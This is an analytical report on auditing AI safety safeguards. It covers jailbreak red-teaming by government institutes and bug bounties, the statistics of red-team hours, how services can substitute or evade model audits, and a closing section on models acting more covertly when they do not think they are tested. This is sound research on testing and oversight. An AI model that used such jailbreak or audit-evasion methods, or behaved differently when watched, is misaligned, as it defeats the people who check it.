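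Gray Swan, an outside company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, also tested Astra against the kind of hijacking that CAISI used. It tried 1,810 planted-instruction attacks, and OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 tries at a scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks in competitions held before May 2026, months before Astra's release, so the results measure resistance to existing attacks. CAISI designed its attack for the specific product and used software flaws, which a collection of prompts would not contain.

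### Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has classifiers that flag topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a topic in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

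The system card lists tests of the cyber safeguards by UK AISI, bug bounty participants, other outsiders and Anthropic itself. From all the evidence, Anthropic (2026) concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Like UK AISI's closing view of OpenAI's safeguards, this is a judgement about the effort required. It does not establish how many people could make that effort. Anthropic's general policy is to let outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

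The design of Fable 5 changes what counts as a successful attack. Fable 5 answers requests that get past its classifiers, but in the app, Opus 4.8 may answer requests that trigger them. An auditor who judges only the text could mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for a breach of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tells app users which model answered, so the auditor can avoid this mistake. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly and trigger the classifiers get a block by default, with a category that gives the reason. OpenAI's private testers needed a special interface to learn which stages had blocked them, but any customer who writes software for Fable 5, including an attacker, gets a similar kind of signal.

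Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also allow a comparison that most products don't, because their weights are identical. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tasks such as writing exploits. The difference shows that the classifiers recognise cyber work and keep the stronger model from handling it. However, these tests measure ability and use undisguised requests, so they don't show what happens when someone disguises a request, which is what the red-teamers were there to find out.

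Anthropic thinks that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the biological capabilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Testing Fable 5 with prompts doesn't assess this risk, which would remain even if the tests found no flaws in the safeguards.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026 with the same safeguards as Fable 5, apart from one change to what it allows in work on vulnerabilities in source code. The outside work by UK AISI that Anthropic mentions in the summary of the model's card measured what Opus 5 can do on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Judging how well the safeguards hold on Opus 5 therefore depends on how much of the evidence from Fable 5 also applies to it.

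### Weaknesses in the design of the tests

OpenAI says that UK AISI's access helped the institute find failures that would be much harder for malicious users to discover, and Anthropic says that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries. Both claims are plausible, and the experiment with MELON supports the view that knowing a design helps an attacker. But neither company had an equally skilled team attack the same version for the same time without the inside information. The well-informed testers found serious flaws, but without that comparison it's unclear how many they would have found anyway.

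Another limitation is that the developer may supply the test queries. For the tests before ChatGPT agent's launch, OpenAI supplied the biological requests that CAISI and UK AISI used, and its policies defined what counted as misuse. There are good reasons for this, since the requests are themselves sensitive and a fixed list lets a developer compare one round with the next. Using the developer's queries is hardly a limitation when an attack succeeds, because the developer has little basis for calling them unfair. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided.

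The length of the list limits how far even a success generalises. If an attack works on all n queries, and they are a random sample from a larger set of harmful requests, the lower 95% bound on its success rate over the whole set is

0.05^(1/n)

With ten queries the bound is 74%, and with fifty it is 94%. OpenAI hasn't published the number for the 2025 tests.

Who wrote the list of test requests matters more when testers find nothing. A developer may leave out a dangerous request because nobody there thought of it, in which case its policy and classifiers probably miss it too. Testers might notice the gap if they write some of the requests themselves, starting from the threat model rather than the policy. UK AISI had biosecurity specialists who could have done this, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether they did.

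Developers also publish selectively. They have a legitimate reason to withhold the details of attacks, but that doesn't explain why they leave out counts that would help no attacker. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds, but not how many it found in each round. The same total could include four in the first round and none in the last, in which case the repairs were probably working. It could also include one in the first and three in the last, which would mean that either the testers were improving faster than the safeguards or the repairs had created new vulnerabilities.

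Counts from two teams would be more useful still. Suppose a second team had attacked the same version and found six universal attacks, three of which were among UK AISI's seven. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap. If a and b are the numbers that the two teams found and m is the number they have in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m = 7 × 6 / 3 = 14

The teams would have found ten different attacks between them, so about four would remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that every attack was equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. People would also have to agree on when two jailbreaks are the same. Readers would still learn more from a rough figure than from a list of repaired flaws. Several teams tested ChatGPT agent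 in the summer of 2025, so OpenAI may already have some of the data.

The public record has the least information on whether the repairs worked. UK AISI did attack OpenAI's strengthened prototypes again as part of its rounds of testing, and its view that the system had improved is the closest thing to a published retest. In July 2025, OpenAI promised to send UK AISI the updated version of ChatGPT agent after patching the seven attacks, but the September account doesn't report whether those repairs worked. Neither company's account reports that anyone repeated CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent after the fix, or tested Anthropic's restructured safeguards with the encoding that had beaten the old ones.

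Rerunning the original attack is only a first check, because a patch can block the exact prompts in a report but let through close variations. OpenAI tried variations on old jailbreaks when it tested Astra, but its own staff knew which attacks the developers had seen. Outside testers could run a stricter check by giving the developer some working examples of each kind of weakness, withholding others, and trying those on the repaired system. If the withheld examples still worked, the developer would know that its fix blocked the reported prompts without removing the underlying weakness. Because the testers would be withholding working attacks on a live product, they would have to run the check within days and hand over the remaining examples as soon as it was done.

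## Red-team hours and bug bounties as measures of robustness

Few people will ever test a safeguard stack with the access that UK AISI and CAISI had, but developers also invite much larger groups to attack their safeguards from outside, often through bug bounties, and then announce how long the safeguards lasted. The meaning of a claim that a system withstood 3,000 hours of attack depends on who spent the hours, what they could earn, how the developer counted the time and what it would have accepted as a break. Anthropic has published enough about its trials of Constitutional Classifiers to answer most of these questions.

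### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who built the original classifiers, ran the first trial through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many it answered. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, so they knew more than ordinary customers. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

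Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000" red-teaming hours is an estimate, since nobody timed the participants. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short blocks of time, counted every block in which a person had used the system, and calibrated the totals against hours that some participants reported in a survey. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the headline figure comes from the low end of the interval. They warn that people may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would inflate the estimate.

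About 183 people were active, which means they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They spent an average of about 26 hours each over two months, or 4,720 hours in total. If every hour is equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, only the total matters, and 4,720 hours without one suggest a rate below about one per 1,600 hours (3 divided by 4,720, by the rule for clean trials given earlier). But if an attacker needs 100 hours to learn how a system behaves before finding anything, all 183 people will fail if they stop after 26 hours, and adding more people who stop that early won't help.

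The number of attempts also overstates the strength of the test, because most would have failed even without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of them on a helpful-only model, only about 16% drew an answer that counted as harmful. They think participants had often disguised a question so heavily that even this model no longer gave the information. Refusal training reduced the rate to about 14%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%, so the classifiers clearly did most of the blocking.

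The size of the prize affects how long people try. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour and thinks they have a 10% chance of winning $15,000 has reason to spend about 15 hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or roughly $20 per estimated hour of red-teaming. A government that wanted weapons information could pay a skilled team far more. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, which gave them little reason to seek more detailed answers.

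### What Anthropic counted as a break

None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions at that half-detail standard. Nine got answers to more than six, so Anthropic would have announced nine successful attacks if it had required only seven answers. At a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report got answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

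The choice of questions mattered as much as the grading standard. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question that met the half-detail standard, but only four did for the hardest. An attack had to get an answer to the hardest question to count as universal, so replacing one or two questions could have changed the main result.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on some of the questions would also reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their choice with a simple model of a weapons project as a series of steps, each of which needs the AI's help. They take their most successful participant as a guide and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a partial answer is useless, the chance of completing ten steps is

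0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1%. They stress that the model is only illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. It also describes a novice who needs help with everything. An expert who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer, and OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent includes such experts. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for skilled attackers and weakest for novices.

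Some of the partial successes were less dangerous than their scores implied. The best reports often relied on answers that earned points by being very long, or on questions reworded so innocently that the answers were of little use for causing harm. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers.

One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. Because of a programming error, participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifiers had worked. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but an audit of the whole system would have to count the report, because a customer who exploited the same error would have got the same text.

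The tested version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately favoured robustness, but that refusal rate was too high for a commercial product. They then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 extra refusals) and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Human red-teamers had spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version. The main evidence for the practical version's robustness came from 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time on the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers.

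### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours, or 11 hours per person. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, which suggests that it counted only people who passed at least one level as participants.

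Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, so a five-day challenge would have ended with an announcement that nobody had beaten the system. Four entrants cleared them in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline because it involved feeding the model parts of an answer. HackerOne says the other two used several different jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

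"No universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours" and "one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours" sound like opposite results, yet they are statistically almost the same. If a universal jailbreak was equally likely to turn up in any hour of either trial, and exactly one turned up, there was a 44% chance that it would be in the challenge:

3,700 / (3,700 + 4,720) ≈ 0.44

The trials also differed in their questions and rules, so they can't show which system was stronger.

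Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants right away whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live product it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26%. In most of those cases, participants ran the grader again.

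### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of classifiers in a similar way and reported how often people found a "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The oldest system they tested has the same two-classifier design as the one in the first bounty, but it uses newer models and has a much lower refusal rate. The computing costs in the table are relative to that system.

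| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a linear probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

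The final system uses less than a twenty-fifth as much compute as the oldest one. It refused about one request in 2,000 when Cunningham and colleagues tested it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence that the final system is also more robust is weaker. If testers had found high-risk vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four, but they found one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, but they weren't. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which works out to an attempt about every 32 seconds, so many attempts must have been small variations or scripted. Cunningham and colleagues had also changed the questions and the payment scheme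 before testing the two-stage system.

The final system's one high-risk vulnerability took one person 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest "minimum discovery time" of the four systems. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even when all are equally hard, so this measure favours systems with fewer discoveries.

Everyone in the trial, including those who found nothing, spent a total of 1,736 hours, while the person who succeeded spent 30. The total is the more relevant figure for a developer worried about a random customer. A developer worried about a talented and determined attacker should use the 30 hours, which is nearly 60 times smaller. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on only one discovery. The 95% interval for the group's rate runs from one discovery per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

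Testers of the oldest system found four jailbreaks that drew half-detail answers to all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each. The systems were different, so this doesn't prove that more persistent participants would have broken the system in the first bounty, but it does show that 26 hours per person is not long for this kind of work.

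### Sixteen biologists and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's campaign with 16 biosafety-trained red-teamers produced no figure for red-team hours. All 16 had taken part in earlier biosafety tests for the company. They used an early version of ChatGPT agent's web page, with its refusal training and early versions of the filters in place, and saw only what a customer would see. Each chose a scoring guide based on OpenAI's threat model, tried to score as many points as possible, and then submitted the conversations.

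Of the 179 submissions, 16 (9%) scored above OpenAI's internal threshold. This isn't an attack success rate, because the red-teamers submitted only what they thought worth sending, which leaves their failed attempts out of the total, and 25 of the submissions were complaints that the agent had been too cautious with safe biology. OpenAI doesn't say how many people produced the 16. One person could have produced them all with one good trick, or each red-teamer could have found one.

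Three other groups attacked the biological safeguards before launch: FAR.AI, UK AISI and CAISI. OpenAI gives no separate count for CAISI, so the table leaves it out:

| Testers | Access | Time | What the count refers to | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs | Web page only | Not published | Submissions above OpenAI's threshold | 16 |
| FAR.AI | Not described | 40 hours | Vulnerabilities that beat some of the layers | 3 |
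| UK AISI | Policy text and monitors' reasoning as well | Four rounds of attack and repair | Universal attacks | 7 |

The two results count different things, so they don't show that the outsiders found twice as much as the insiders. One universal attack could generate hundreds of high-scoring submissions, and 16 submissions might contain no universal attack. The 16 red-teamers were well placed to recognise dangerous biology, while UK AISI's team also included people who attack AI models professionally. UK AISI was also attacking a system that changed from round to round. A fair comparison would test one version of the product and count results in one unit. For example, OpenAI could have tried the method from each of the 16 submissions on the requests it gave UK AISI, to see whether any worked on all of them.

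In a separate study, OpenAI tested people closer to the novices in its threat model. They had backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, and after at least a day of practice with ChatGPT agent they took 60-minute quizzes about producing two known biological agents. On one quiz, people with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those with ordinary search tools. On the other, they averaged 36.9%, compared with 37.8%. OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects, and found none. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months that OpenAI expects a real attempt to take.

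After launch, OpenAI opened a bug bounty for ChatGPT agent, in which selected researchers try to get through a series of steps with a single jailbreak strategy. A bounty like this keeps running after the auditors leave and can catch attacks that nobody knew about at launch. But when no reports come in, outsiders can't tell whether hundreds of people tried and failed or hardly anyone tried. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also prefer to keep it, or to sell it for more than the prize. A lack of reports would be informative only if the developer published how many people took part and how much they attempted.

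### The time an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer prohibited biology requests, and more than seven hours for the second. An attack succeeded if it made the system comply with a high share of such requests. This criterion doesn't show whether the answers were accurate.

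Ministers presented this as a trend. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time rose from minutes to hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is right, but the comparison covers only two systems, and the experts did different work on each. They found and applied an already public vulnerability to the first, but had to invent a new attack for the second. If that vulnerability had not been public, the first system might also have taken hours.

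Other differences are nearly as large as the improvement over time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of UK AISI's red team, gives these approximate figures:

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biology | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
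| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The improvement from the older of the two systems to the newest model from the least careful developer is about threefold, if Davies's 30 minutes also refers to biology. There might be no improvement for requests outside biology. Models that anyone can download are even easier to break, because users can remove the refusal training and switch off any other protections.

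UK AISI attributes the gains in robustness to developers' work on defences. More capable models are not much harder to break. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). By late 2025, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the expert, and the Institute doesn't say in its chapter on safeguards how much inside knowledge its experts had during the timed tests. Seven hours would be reassuring if they could see the monitor's reasoning, since a customer would probably need much longer. But if they had only the public product, any equally skilled customer could do the same in a working day. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, but it hasn't published a measurement of how much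 longer.

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar estimate is easier to reproduce than a day of expert work, and an attacker can compare it with a budget. But it covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and for models that withstood them it gives only a minimum.

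Hours and dollars also measure only how hard a jailbreak was to find the first time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a broader rating scale for jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points on each of four components: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of cyber attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Two jailbreaks that each took seven hours to find could get very different ratings if one needs an expert every time and the other is text anyone can paste. The Forum is still taking comments on the draft and advises against relying on it yet.

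### Hours go out of date

In the bug bounty for Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage classifiers, 569,000 attempts produced no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated black-box method that defeated classifiers which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

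The earlier figures correctly measured how well the classifiers resisted people using the methods of the time, but those methods improved. Davies expects this to continue because, in two years of testing, his team has answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. Automation also makes hours harder to compare, since a hundred AI agents running for a day do 2,400 hours of work at a cost largely unrelated to that of 2,400 hours of human expertise.

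A developer could measure how quickly its robustness figures go out of date by keeping a frozen copy of an old safeguard stack and running each new attack method against it. If a program took one afternoon to break a stack that people had failed to break in 3,000 hours, auditors would have little reason to trust a similar figure for the current stack until someone had run the program on it too.

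## Whether the system tested is the system in use

Developers change their safeguards during and after an audit, so a finding can stop applying even if attackers learn nothing new. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI had broken one version of the model's cyber safeguards but had been unable to check the final version.

### The GPT-5.5 test

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all of OpenAI's malicious cyber queries. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguard stack several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective because of "a configuration issue in the version provided".

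UK AISI's account, as summarised by Digital Watch, agrees about the jailbreak, the updates and the failed verification. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports instead that the configuration issue was in "the deployed version". If the fault affected only the testers' copy, the public safeguards may have worked as OpenAI intended, but if it affected the product, customers may have been using a misconfigured stack. OpenAI's wording suggests a faulty test copy, and The Decoder may have paraphrased loosely. Either way, UK AISI had not confirmed that the repairs worked.

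OpenAI also reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside red-teaming campaigns. But OpenAI had been able to study those attacks, and it doesn't say whether the final configuration also blocked UK AISI's jailbreak. Even if it did, UK AISI might soon have found another.

A new attempt to jailbreak GPT-5.5's final configuration would probably have succeeded, judging by tests of the next release, GPT-5.6, which had more elaborate safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

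The published results on GPT-5.5's abilities also differ. In OpenAI's card, the model completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts and passed 66.7% of expert-level tasks on the first try. Digital Watch reports 2 of 10 attempts and an average pass rate of 71.4%. UK AISI may have run more trials, or it may have received a newer version than the "representative launch checkpoint" OpenAI originally gave it. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance. If testers published a version identifier with every result, readers could tell which model each figure describes.

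### How a result can fail to carry over

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on the configuration. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded 83.0% of the time, almost the same as the 83.6% it scored without a jailbreak. With the safeguards used early in testing, the success rate was 10.0%. After further mitigations it was zero, so an auditor who had published the 10.0% figure would have been describing safeguards that OpenAI had already replaced.

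Newer versions aren't always safer. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, the share of safe responses fell slightly over two releases, from 96.1% for GPT-5.4 to 95.8% for GPT-5.5 and 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before rising again with Astra. Updates can also come so quickly that a six-week audit could be out of date before the auditors finish writing it. OpenAI published a separate safety document for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, a month after the original release. Its *Deployment safety* page has two entries for October updates to GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had added to the Astra system card only on 22 September.

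A single name can also cover several systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* describes a different model from the GPT-5.5 that UK AISI tested. The card calls the tested model GPT-5.5 Thinking "to avoid confusion". GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but runs more computation in parallel, and OpenAI generally treats results for one as strong evidence about the other. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI updated the Astra card to include "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An auditor who had tested Astra in a chat window would have learned little about an agent that keeps working unattended.

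Account enforcement also varies by product. Businesses that build services on GPT-5.5 can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business. The identifier is optional, so an audit of a service that uses it may not apply to one that doesn't. Access can also depend on location. For GPT-5.6's trusted-access programme, OpenAI is taking extra steps to restrict access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk.

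Daybreak Blue is an access tier for vetted users who do defensive security work. Under it, Sol and Astra both completed 100% of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who take over trusted accounts. Someone who steals one may not need a jailbreak, and an audit that used only ordinary accounts would not have tested this route.

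Developers also adjust thresholds to reduce costs and complaints. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The company chose to start conservatively and plans to reduce the effect on legitimate users after launch while keeping the system robust. This is sensible, but it can weaken the protection that an auditor measured. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful texts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages four standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts will miss about 5% of harmful ones. If the developer raises the threshold until it flags only 0.1% of harmless texts, the classifier will miss about 18% of harmful ones.

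Some differences between the tested system and the deployed one make the product look weaker than it is. For example, UK AISI tested without account bans in 2025, so its testers faced one fewer safeguard than real attackers would.

### Comparing outputs

Most research on checking which model a service runs concerns dishonest resellers, who charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. Auditors can use the same methods to check whether a developer still serves the version they tested. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical check of whether two sets of data come from the same source. It also provides a million replies from five models, including altered versions, on which researchers can try such tests.

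The auditor sends the same prompts to a saved copy of the tested system and to the public service, then measures how similar the replies are. If k is a score for the similarity of two replies to the same prompt, a common measure of the distance between the two sets is

D = average k within the first set + average k within the second set − 2 × average k between the sets

If both sets come from the same system, replies are about as similar between sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating the split and calculation perhaps a thousand times. If the original D is larger than 95% of these values, the auditor rejects the claim that the systems are the same, at the 5% significance level.

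*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. It tests eight model configurations with prompts from two sets of harmful requests and with mathematics and science questions. One provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models on the mathematics and science questions, and a separate fingerprinting method also found discrepancies. According to the paper, a pass does not certify a provider as honest, because the test covers only the samples collected.

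A test can also flag a harmless change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often its audit flagged different kinds of change with a sample size of 80. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| What changed | Estimated share of replies from another model | Audits that raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
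| Temperature of zero | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 14% | 61% |
| A different base model | 53% | 78% |

In the last row, the service had completely replaced the model, so the correct estimate was 100%, but 22% of the audits missed the replacement. If the two runs were independent, running the audit twice would catch about 95% of replacements, but it would also flag 15% of small temperature changes at least once, up from 8%. The change in reasoning effort would be a false alarm for a customer worried about fraud, but a safeguard auditor would want to know about it. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to get around them, so a developer that reduced reasoning to save money might weaken the refusals without changing the model.

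Replacing only some of the replies is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service that answers each request with a substitute model with probability ρ. If ρ is 1%, the chance that 80 requests include no substituted reply at all is

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

No analysis of those 80 replies could reveal the substitution. Honest services also choose their own temperature and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them, so an auditor must allow for many legitimate versions of one model. To deal with this, *API-TAIL* runs the claimed model locally and calculates how probable each word of a reply would have been, adjusting for temperature. It then looks for words the model would almost never choose. The method needs the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

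A provider that expects an audit can also try to defeat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways to do so, including randomly mixing models and recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that methods based only on outputs are often unreliable against realistic substitution. It proposes checking the summaries of reasoning that some services show their users.

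Two services with the same model will give equivalent answers to a mathematics question even if only one has a classifier for weapons requests, because the classifier does nothing on such a question. To compare whole systems, including safeguards, an auditor has to include requests that the safeguards should block, and preferably some that they only just block. An auditor with grey-box access can more simply record the classifier's exact scores on a few hundred fixed texts and repeat the measurement later. Retraining the classifier would change nearly all the scores, while a new threshold would change some of the verdicts but none of the scores.

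### Commitments, secure hardware and proofs

Cryptography can provide stronger evidence than a comparison of outputs. The simplest tool is a commitment. During the audit, the developer puts the weights, classifiers, thresholds and policy text through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. The developer hands over

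c = H(files, r)

where r is a random number that prevents anyone from checking guesses about the files. Later, someone with access to the files and r can recalculate c and see whether anything has changed. A single corrected spelling mistake in the policy would change c completely, so the developer should commit to each component separately. The auditor can then see that the policy has changed but the classifier has not.

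A commitment proves which files the developer had, but not which ones its servers use. Attestation can provide part of that evidence. A secure processor hashes the software and data as it loads them. It then signs the hash, along with a fresh random number from the auditor, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the commitment. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old signature. The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

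In a real product, the model, topic classifier, monitor model and account records may run on different machines. Even if attestation shows that each machine has loaded the right files, text can still reach the user without passing through the monitor, as happened with the configuration faults UK AISI found in 2025. The software that routes text between machines would need attestation too.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular reply came from running the committed weights on a particular input, without revealing the weights. The developer translates the model's calculation into a list of equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because it has to cover every arithmetic operation the model does, which is about 200 billion per token for a model with 100 billion parameters. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running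 the model, a reply that took ten seconds to write would take nearly three hours to prove.

The developer would have to prove only a sample of its replies. It could commit to a log of all replies, and the auditor would then choose 300 at random for proof. If 1% of the logged replies had come from a different system, there would be a 95% chance that the 300 included at least one, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for it. The auditor could send some requests from ordinary accounts to check that the log was complete.

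Charnock and colleagues discuss secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor) and zero-knowledge proofs as ways to give auditors deeper access without exposing trade secrets. They think both tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate before anyone can use them reliably at scale. The table compares how much of a product each check can cover.

| Check | Coverage | What can still go wrong |
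|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Whole stack, but only on the prompts sent | Rare substitutions, or a provider that recognises the test |
| Word probabilities from the weights | One model | Changes to classifiers, monitors or bans |
| Commitment | Any files, including thresholds and policy | The servers may use other files |
| Attestation | Whole stack if every machine takes part | Text may bypass a machine, or someone may break the chip's security |
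| Zero-knowledge proof | The calculation proved, most likely one model | Anything outside that calculation |

None of these methods can show that human reviewers still look at flagged accounts as promptly as they did during the audit.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if the system in use is identical to the one tested, a model may behave differently when it appears to be under test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can't deal with it by reading outputs alone. Apollo tests models for deception on behalf of developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but the paper supports its argument with experiments.

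In one experiment, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as hiding important information from the user, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed activations associated with being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

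Reading a model's reasoning also misses some cases where the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that interpret its activations detected unspoken signs of this awareness in 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to the activations. If the developer suppresses this awareness in versions of the model it uses for its own tests, Apollo wants evaluators to have those versions too.

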